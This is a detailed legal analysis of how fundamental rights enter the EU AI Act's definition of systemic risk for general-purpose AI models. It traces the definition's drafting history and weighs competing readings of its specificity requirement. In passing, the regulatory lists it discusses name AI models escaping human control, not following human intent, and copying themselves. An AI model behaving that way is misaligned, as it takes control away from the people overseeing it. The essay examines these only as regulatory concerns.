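# Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act's concept of systemic risk for general-purpose AI models

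## The AI Act, general-purpose models and two ways of describing AI harm

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under Article 1, its purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers negative effects on fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. One legal concept therefore covers harms ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to biological weapons, and it is not obvious that it can work for both kinds of harm.

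### AI systems and general-purpose models

The Act defines an AI system, such as a tool that screens CVs, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3(63), which appears in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the 2024 text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The European Commission, citing recital 97 in the questions and answers on its AI Act Service Desk, says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with a chat window and filters, and the same model may be part of many other systems.

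The Act covers AI systems and general-purpose models in separate chapters because its method for classifying systems does not work for models. It classifies systems by intended purpose, which the European Commission describes as the approach of existing EU product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a sensitive use in one of eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider must then meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same model can draft a poem, rank job applicants and write malicious code, so Chapter V of the Act classifies these models by what they can do.

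That choice makes some risks to fundamental rights harder to identify. The Commission explains that some organisations that use high-risk systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment because certain risks to rights can be fully identified only when one knows the context of use. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants knows who applies and what it does with the ranking, but the developer of the underlying model usually does not.

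According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds its model into its own system and markets that system has normally placed the model on the market too. Selling only finished products therefore does not exempt it from the duties on models. The exception applies only when the use is purely internal, is not essential to any product or service for others and does not affect the rights of natural persons, and the model does not present systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes an existing model, meaning that it trains the model further, does not automatically become the provider of a new model with a provider's duties, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the model guidelines.

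### How a model comes to count as a systemic-risk model

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. Models in this class are called systemic-risk models here. The first way is for the model to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Providers and regulators are to judge these capabilities with technical tools, including benchmarks.

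The first route is easier to apply because the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps, such as multiplications). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens. In July 2025 CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it. The Commission may change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the figure was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the text consolidated on 27 July 2026.

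The second route is designation by the Commission, which may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, under which a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The word "impact" leaves some room to designate a model that matters for reasons other than its capabilities.

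Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments fail, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, on new grounds.

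The Commission's public summary describes models above the threshold as presumed to pose systemic risks, but the presumption in Article 51(2) concerns their capabilities. The duties therefore apply without anyone having to show that a model endangers privacy or equality, and a weaker model that reproduces prejudice against a minority is not classed as posing systemic risk unless the Commission designates it. Harm to rights becomes relevant only when the provider has to identify its model's systemic risks, or earlier if it argues that there are none.

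### Four duties and the office that enforces them

Article 55(1) obliges the provider of a systemic-risk model to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its marketing or its use;
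- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties add to those in Article 53 for all general-purpose models, which cover technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright and a public summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model presents systemic risk.

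The four duties do not use the words "fundamental rights". They cover rights indirectly, through the definition of systemic risk and, less visibly, through the duty to report serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), serious incidents include infringements of Union law obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition refers to incidents involving an AI system, so a report about a model will often start from something that happened in a product built on it.

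The AI Office enforces these duties. It is legally a function of the European Commission, and the Act's references to it are references to the Commission. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Office may evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, while models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

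In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendments did not change the classification rules, the four duties or the definition of systemic risk. They expanded the AI Office's role by giving it exclusive competence over many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Exceptions include certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. When a developer's own chatbot harms its users, the same authority will usually supervise both the chatbot and the model.

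### What a code of practice is in law

Article 55 contains very little detail on how a provider should assess a risk. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code in a process organised by the Commission. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

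Under Article 55(2), a provider "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard gives the provider a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that it complies with the Act, but only for the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Experts have disagreed about the legal effect of signing the code, and CSET made the understandable mistake of writing that the code itself offers a presumption of conformity.

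The code's own text agrees. In its statement of objectives, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the drafters recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Digital Omnibus removed any remaining doubt. In recital 41 the legislators wrote that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. (The recital refers to Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, where it evidently means Article 55(2).)

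The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code a stronger status. The original Article 56(6), as recorded by artificialintelligenceact.eu, let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". Under the amended *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations, taking utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit, and publishes the result. The Commission and the Board had already confirmed that the present code is adequate. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, which is left over from the earlier text, but recital 41 allows providers to rely on codes "assessed as adequate".

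Signing still has advantages. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and it takes commitments under a code into account when it sets fines, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out. But the code cannot reduce what the Act requires. If it requires less work on discrimination than Article 55 does, a signatory that follows the code fully may still be in breach of the Act. It therefore matters how much Article 55 requires, which depends partly on what counts as an AI harm.

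### The Charter and the rights framing

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has been legally binding since 2009 and has the same legal status as the EU treaties. Among other things, it protects human dignity, private life, personal data, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. It mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. It affects private companies mostly through legislation such as the AI Act.

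Most Charter rights are not absolute, but whoever restricts one has to justify the restriction. The Digital Omnibus, for example, bans certain AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. In recital 14, the legislators acknowledged that this ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They defended the interference on the grounds that it serves an objective of general interest, protects the rights of others, is closely tailored, has a basis in law, leaves the essence of both freedoms intact, and is proportionate.

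The rights framing applies this way of thinking to AI. It treats a harm as a wrong to people or groups who hold legal rights, so one asks who suffered it, which right it affected and whether anyone can justify it. The harm need not be physical or catastrophic. Recital 9 of the Omnibus gives the example of biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences, which can in effect exclude certain groups from public services.

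Face recognition in public places illustrates what the framing captures. The Commission points out that 99% accuracy may seem good but is a considerable risk when an error can put an innocent person under suspicion, and that even a 0.1% error rate matters at a train station. If 100,000 people pass through the station in a day, the system will make about 100 mistakes at that rate. Each person it wrongly flags has a grievance, which the 99,900 correct results don't remedy. Accuracy can also vary with a person's ethnicity, age or gender. The errors then fall more heavily on some groups, and the overall rate doesn't show this.

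### The safety framing

People who work on AI safety usually start from the event they want to prevent, whether an accident, deliberate misuse, or a loss of control in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They rank these events by likelihood and severity. Article 3(2) of the AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Commission's examples of systemic risk also take this approach. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs.

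CSET's account of the code shows how a provider applies this framing. The provider identifies a risk, writes scenarios for how it could materialise, tests the model, and estimates the risk's probability and severity. It then compares the result with risk tiers it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. It releases the model only once every systemic risk is acceptable.

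A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon fits this procedure well. An attack may be unlikely but could kill an enormous number of people, and no victim can bring a complaint before it happens. The developer can still investigate the risk before release, without knowing which companies will later build which products on the model. For instance, it can run a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help.

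The rights framing fits that case poorly because nobody's rights have been infringed yet. At the train station the safety framing is the awkward one, since the operator would have to settle on a tolerable number of innocent suspects. The contrast is not absolute, because Charter law also permits proportionate interferences, but the framings differ in who decides and to whom the decision-maker answers. A restriction of a Charter right must be justifiable in court if the person affected challenges it. Under the code, as CSET notes, providers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable.

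## Where the concept of systemic risk came from and how rights entered it

Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" for decades before anyone applied it to AI, and their concept had nothing to do with individual rights. The EU added rights to the concept in its 2022 law on online platforms. Working quickly in the autumn of 2023, the AI Act's negotiators borrowed from both versions. The definition they were considering on 28 November still left out fundamental rights.

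### Finance and the collapse of a whole system

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the concept of systemic risk back to the Great Depression, when local bank failures set off others across the financial system. Economists formalised it in the 1980s and 1990s, and it became firmly established in EU law as a result of the 2008 financial crisis. Regulation 1092/2010 founded the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system for such risks. Article 2(c) of the Regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy.

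The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz describes systemic risk as the probability that one event starts a series of losses that accumulate along a chain of institutions or markets. For example, a bank fails and cannot repay what it borrowed from three others. Those three sell assets to raise cash, which lowers prices and puts other banks that hold the same assets in trouble. Customers hear of this and withdraw their money from banks that had been sound.

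Kaufman and Scott, in one of the most cited definitions of systemic risk, contrast breakdowns in an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts. The danger comes from the connections between the parts. If a bank overcharges a million customers but stays solvent, the harm is widespread and may well be illegal, but it is not systemic in this sense.

The idea of systemic risk had begun to spread beyond banking by 2003, when an OECD report applied it to other systems that societies depend on, such as health, transport and telecommunications (cited in Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). Carey's own example is aviation, which brings help to a disaster quickly but can also carry a virus around the world. This wider concept still concerned systems that stop working.

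### The Digital Services Act and harm to rights

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, changed what the term refers to. Under Article 34, very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess their systemic risks at least once a year. The article lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights;
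- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

Little of the financial mechanism remains, because nobody has to show that one failure causes another. If a platform's algorithm showed job advertisements mostly to men, that could count as a systemic risk even if the platform, the advertisers and the labour market all kept working normally. The law does not define systemic risk, and Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads its list of systemic risks as open-ended.

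*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes a study of Russian disinformation, published by the Commission in 2023, that proposed a test for when a risk becomes systemic. The test combines a judgement of how dangerous a piece of content is in its context with a measure of how many people see it. Very dangerous content reaches the systemic level with a small audience, while milder content needs a large one. Because the test looks at reach instead of a chain, the overcharging bank would probably qualify.

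The Digital Services Act also made rights part of a procedure that resembles the safety framing. Platforms assess the risks, mitigate them under Article 35 and submit to outside audits, without anyone having to complain that their rights were infringed. This is legally odd because the Charter mainly binds public authorities. Hacker and colleagues call it controversial that the law presupposes that Charter rights apply between platforms and their users.

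### Parliament's duties for every foundation model

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category of systemic risk. Suppliers of pre-trained models were expected to do little more than cooperate with the companies that built systems from those models. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. That position covered general-purpose AI only in connection with high-risk uses, and Kutterer points out that a provider could have avoided regulation by excluding those uses in its terms.

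Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react. Its amendments, adopted on 14 June 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2023), included duties for providers of "foundation models". Stanford researchers coined this term in 2021 for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The Act's term for roughly the same thing is "general-purpose AI model".

The central duty was in Article 28b(2)(a), which PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* summarises. Providers would have had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, health, safety, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not mitigate.

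Rights were therefore in the rules on models from the start of the negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission (trilogues), with the same standing as health and safety. The duty applied to every foundation model, whatever its size, and a provider could not escape it by showing that the harm was small in scale or that weaker models caused it too.

### The first texts on systemic risk in general-purpose AI

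The term "systemic risk" came from the Council's side of the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 17 October, appears to be the earliest negotiating document to link it to general-purpose AI. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, wrote the note to test possible compromises before a trilogue a week later.

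Spain proposed three tiers of requirements, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two other companies. The first set transparency requirements for all foundation models, and the second added requirements for "very capable" ones. The third introduced the term systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose AI systems "used at scale" would have had to assess and mitigate risks, "also covering possible systemic risks".

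The presidency's proposal clearly drew on the Digital Services Act (DSA). A system would have counted as used at scale if it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, and the second figure is the DSA's own threshold. Both figures were in square brackets, which meant they were not yet settled. The presidency also wanted a register of "vetted red-testers", outside experts who would try to elicit unwanted behaviour from models, and explicitly modelled it on the DSA's "trusted flaggers".

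However, it did not copy the treatment of harm to rights as a systemic risk. The presidency wanted a new AI Office to watch for harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and mentioned serious or systemic risks separately. Its examples of the latter were risks to life or public health at large and negative effects on democratic processes.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, Parliament gave up its demand for uniform rules on all foundation models after the trilogue of 24 October. On 5 November the presidency presented a draft under which providers of the most powerful models would assess the models' systemic risks. In under three weeks, the term "systemic risk" had shifted from widely used systems to highly capable models, and so from reach, the platform law's criterion, towards capability, the concern of the safety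 framing.

That plan nearly failed. France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks come from how AI systems are applied, not from the technology itself. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, in line with principles the G7 had just agreed, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Their proposal still addressed discrimination to some extent, since developers would have published the results of bias studies. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, described the negotiations as stalled on 1 December, with Parliament insisting on requirements, the Commission and the Spanish presidency favouring two tiers, and the Council divided.

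### Eight days between two definitions

The first full definition is in a second presidency note, dated 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as the first note. It defined "systemic risk at Union level" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with the potential for serious negative impact on "products, capital and services and the society as a whole". This wording seems to focus on the internal market. The definition also names risks to national security, public policy and public health, but does not mention fundamental rights.

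Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, included fundamental rights. It required "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on at least one of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. It dropped the earlier references to products and capital. The new phrase is almost the same as the Digital Services Act's wording for harm to rights, with "reasonably" added.

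None of these drafts records who asked for the change, but circumstantial evidence suggests that Parliament is the most likely source. It had put fundamental rights on its own list in June, and on 15 November Brando Benifei, one of its two lead members (co-rapporteurs) on the Act, said it would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights* reports this as a remark about the negotiations as a whole, not about this definition. The negotiators settled the rules on models in the first 22 hours of the final trilogue, which began on 6 December, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

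Kutterer, who analysed a leaked version of 7 December, similarly concludes that the agreement took its substance from Parliament and its structure from the Council, along with elements of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Commission also contributed, since the text of 6 December marks its changes against an earlier Commission compromise proposal. Commission staff may well have supplied the wording from the platform law, regardless of who wanted rights included.

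Parliament got the words into the December text, but in a much narrower duty. Its June version had covered all foundation models, while the December one covered only those with systemic risk. The computing threshold for systemic risk was the one that still applies, a tenth of the figure in the November note. The December text also dropped the environment, democracy and the rule of law from the list of protected interests, although a recital still mentioned democratic processes.

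The November definition already contained the specificity requirement, that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Its drafters had threats to security, public health and the economy in mind. When the negotiators later added rights, they made them subject to a requirement that nobody had designed for them. Within weeks Kutterer noticed the difficulty: most of the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, including bias and privacy, were already known from smaller models.

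The drafts also show where the definition's reference to the market came from. Hacker and colleagues suspect that it stems from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, and from the Act's roots in product safety law. Its immediate source was one of the tests for classifying a model in the November note, "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which a model met if it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. By 6 December, that test had been dropped from the classification rule and its wording had moved into the definition. The same draft added the requirement that a risk can spread "at scale across the value chain". This is the part of the definition closest to Schwarcz's chain, although here a fault passes from a model to the products built on it and no collapse is required.

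In the December text, a systemic risk had to have a significant market impact due to reach "and" negative effects on one of the protected interests. In the adopted Article 3(65), the market impact can arise from reach "or" from those negative effects, which on its face makes it easier for harm to rights to qualify as a systemic risk.

### What Recital 110 lists

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* explains systemic risk, and most of that recital was already in the draft of 6 December.

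It begins with three groups of examples. The first covers major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. The second covers negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security. The third covers the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", which resembles the first category in the Digital Services Act. The December draft also included "or otherwise harmful" content, but the legislators deleted those words.

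According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. Misuse also affects these risks, as do the model's reliability, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools, how its provider releases it, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. Of these factors, only fairness belongs mainly to the rights framing.

The longest part lists eight risks that "international approaches have so far identified". Seven have a counterpart in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code for AI developers. According to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), the G7 code was published on 30 October 2023, five weeks before the draft.

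| Risk in Recital 110 | Counterpart in the G7 code |
|---|---|
| Intentional misuse, or loss of control because a model does not follow human intent | None |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to making weapons | The same, with a mention of non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | The same, with a reminder that they can also serve defence |
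| Interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | The same, as an example of risks to health or safety |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | The same |
| Harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies | The same, together with breaches of law, including on privacy and data protection |
| Disinformation or harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights | The same elements, with the first two as examples of such threats |
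| A chain reaction that affects a whole city, field of activity or community | The same |

### Why the rights phrases must come from Hiroshima

The phrases on bias, discrimination and privacy come from the G7 code. The seven shared items appear in the same order in both texts, and much of the wording is identical. Both refer to ways models can "give rise to harmful bias and discrimination", and both use the slightly awkward phrase "harming privacy".

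Small details in the drafting confirm it. The G7 asked developers to "devote attention" to its list, and the December draft also used "devote", which the final text changed to "pay". The draft's own introduction reads "international approaches such have so far identified", as if someone had deleted the name of an example after "such as". In the item on cyber offence, the G7 wrote of "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery". The EU's drafters rearranged the sentence and dropped "which", so the published law still reads "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled".

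The one item without a counterpart, on misuse and alignment with human intent, has a different international source, the Bletchley Declaration. Its wording matches a sentence in that declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at the British government's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023.

The adaptation narrowed the treatment of privacy. The G7 mentions privacy twice, first as a matter of compliance with privacy and data protection law and then among threats to democratic values and human rights. The recital keeps only the second mention, alongside disinformation. A model that leaks one patient's medical records clearly raises a compliance problem, but it is harder to classify as a threat to democratic values and human rights.

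Rights thus entered the definition and the recital by different routes. Article 3(65) uses the EU Charter's term, "fundamental rights", as Parliament had in June. Recital 110 instead uses "human rights", which comes from a voluntary code that the G7 governments, including the United States and Japan, wrote for companies. The code called on developers to consider bias and privacy "as appropriate", in the same list as nuclear weapons and self-replicating models. They were also to mitigate all of these risks, "in particular systemic risks", a term the G7 did not define.

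Only the last item in the list, the chain reaction, closely resembles what financial regulators mean by systemic risk. The others are particular dangers, some of which could set off a chain reaction, though discrimination usually causes harm without one.

France, Germany and Italy had wanted the Hiroshima principles to guide a code of conduct instead of binding rules for models, but the Hiroshima list became part of the explanation of a binding duty.

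## What the legal definition requires of a risk

The negotiators put the definition of systemic risk together in a few days from parts with different origins, and the result is hard to read. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, it is a single sentence that sets three conditions for a risk:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
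- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact can come from "their reach", or from real or predictable harm to one of five interests, among them public security and fundamental rights.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

A risk must meet all three conditions. Harm to fundamental rights appears only in the market condition, as a possible cause of a significant impact. Grave harm to people's rights is therefore not a systemic risk if it is unrelated to high-impact capabilities or cannot spread from a model to other products.

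### Terms that the definition leaves open

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The legislators did not say how to combine the two. Most people would multiply them, and Hacker and colleagues also describe risk as a product. Nor did the legislators say whether a harm becomes more severe when it affects more people, which matters a good deal for discrimination.

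Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Carey calls this definition recursive and objects that nobody can apply it until a model is on the market or developers have worked with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly answer this objection by allowing a provider that disputes its model's classification to submit forecasts of benchmark results. These forecasts can come from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from how performance improves as models grow. In paragraph 38, the Commission adds that it has no fixed level of capability in mind and expects the standard to change over time. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

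Some references in the definition are also unclear. "Their reach" must mean the reach of the models or of their capabilities, since "risk" is singular. RTR, Austria's regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, paraphrases the definition as covering risks specific to a model that has high-impact capabilities. Paragraph 5 of the Commission's guidelines similarly refers to risks specific to the most advanced models. Both tie the risk to the model, while the Act ties it to the model's capabilities. This difference could determine whether a risk to fundamental rights counts as systemic. A risk may be specific to one model because of its training data, or because a popular office program includes it, yet be unrelated to what makes the model advanced.

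Theodoros Karathanasis, whose paper Chair AI Regulation summarises in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds that the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" also cause confusion. They sound alike, but "high-impact" describes where a risk comes from and "significant impact" describes how far its effects extend. Providers could exploit such vagueness, for instance by admitting that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic.

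The value chain condition is the easiest for discrimination to meet. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a systematic bias in a leading language model, which spreads to hiring, lending and content moderation because companies in all these fields build on the same model. They call this vertical spread, in contrast to the horizontal spread among users that the Digital Services Act addresses. The weapons risk fits the condition less naturally. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs access to only one product, and the harm then spreads through the air or the water supply, not through the value chain. The dangerous capability itself arguably spreads through the chain, because every product that gives access to the model may offer it. Since nobody seriously doubts that weapons risks are systemic, the condition cannot be very strict.

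### Three meanings of "specific"

Most of the disagreement concerns the specificity requirement. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, acknowledges in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possible readings of this one:

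- On the category reading, a risk is specific if it belongs to a kind of risk that only the most advanced models pose.
- On the level reading, weaker models may pose the same kind of risk, but its level must be significantly higher in the most advanced ones.
- On the shared-capability reading, it is enough that the risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if many weaker models have it too.

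An example with invented numbers shows how much they differ. Suppose two models are on the market: an older one, which many companies can now match, and a new one that is among the most advanced. Each year, the chance that someone uses the older model to carry out a biological attack is 1 in 100,000, and the chance for the new one is 1 in 1,000. Either attack would kill 10,000 people. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected 0.1 deaths a year for the older model and 10 for the new one.

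Suppose also that recruitment companies use both models to sort job applications. Because of bias, the older model wrongly rejects 3 out of every 100 qualified applicants from an ethnic minority, and the new one rejects 2. If each model handles a million applications a year from these applicants, the older one wrongly rejects 30,000 and the new one 20,000. But if the new model is so popular that it handles 10 million, it wrongly rejects 200,000.

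| Reading | Weapons risk in the example | Discrimination risk in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Not specific, because the older model also gives some help | Not specific, because the older model also discriminates |
| Level | Specific, because the risk is 100 times higher | Lower per application, but nearly seven times higher in total if the new model is more popular |
| Shared capability | Specific | Specific |

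The category reading is implausible because the legislators can hardly have meant to exclude nearly all of the examples they gave in Recital 110. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can also support cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism to some extent, so this reading would exclude all three. Perhaps only loss of control would remain, and only if weaker models cannot act on their own.

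The wording of Article 3(64) gives some support to the shared-capability reading. It requires only that a capability match those of the most advanced models, not that other models lack it. If producing fluent text is such a capability, then discrimination and false statements about people can both be systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this broad, but they conclude that it is not. In Article 51, the legislators linked high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and to the amount of computation used in training. Neither would help much in identifying a capability that a small, cheap model also has. The code likewise lists narrower capabilities, such as cyber offence.

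The level reading is the best supported of the three, and Hacker and colleagues accept it somewhat reluctantly. It fits the Act's definition of risk, since probability and severity are matters of degree, and Recital 110's statement that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. It also explains why weapons risks count as systemic even though weaker models provide some help with weapons. However, it has odd consequences and leaves important questions unanswered.

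Oddly, the absolute size of a danger doesn't matter on this reading. In the example, suppose that two years later a cheap model also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, and that the most advanced models are no worse. The risk would then stop being specific to high-impact capabilities just when many more people could cause it. Hacker and colleagues confirm that, on this reading, a risk that is roughly equal in strong and weak models does not count, however high it is. People who want the code to concentrate on weapons should therefore be careful about relying on the specificity requirement, because it could one day exclude weapons too.

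Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older model may no longer be among the most advanced, even though its users and dangers have not changed. If progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues would prefer to separate the concept of systemic risk from the choice of which companies have duties. Legislators could then limit the duties to large providers or very capable models for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies, without implying that other models pose no systemic risk.

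### How to compare levels of risk

For discrimination, the result depends on whether one compares the rate of harm or the total. There is a good argument for the total, since a harm to 200,000 people is surely more severe than the same harm to 30,000. But the risk has to be specific to the model's capabilities, so it also matters why the new model is more popular. If employers prefer it because it can interview applicants and check long employment records, which the older model cannot, its capabilities explain the additional harm. If they use it because it came with their office software, the cause is the developer's market power.

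Hacker and colleagues take the total view and conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. They find the evidence on bias and model size mixed, but argue that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, which increases the harm. This argument is reasonable but limited, because wide use and high capability don't always go together. A company that sorts a million applications, for example, has an obvious reason to choose a cheap model over the most advanced one. A provider would therefore need to look at how its own model is used.

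It also matters whether one compares models before or after their developers have made them safer. Hacker and colleagues suggest that a model with near-perfect safeguards might not present a systemic risk. The Commission takes the opposite view in paragraph 40 of its guidelines, where it states that a provider cannot escape classification by mitigating the risks or planning to, because the model still poses them. That paragraph concerns the classification of models, but the same principle, if it applies to comparing risks, would affect how discrimination is assessed. Developers often train a model to avoid openly prejudiced answers, which is arguably a mitigation. A provider that points to its model's low rate of bias would then have to show how the model behaved without that training.

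### The case for a narrow reading

The argument that most rights risks fall outside a provider's duties has five premises:

1. Article 55 obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and no others.
2. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.
3. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, not general abilities such as writing text.
4. A risk that weaker models pose to roughly the same degree is not specific to those capabilities.
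5. Weaker models discriminate and violate privacy to roughly the same degree as the most advanced ones.

If all these premises are true, a provider has no duty under Article 55 to deal with discrimination or loss of privacy. The premises about Article 55 and specificity come directly from the text of the Act. The premise about weaker models posing the same risk is the level reading stated in negative form.

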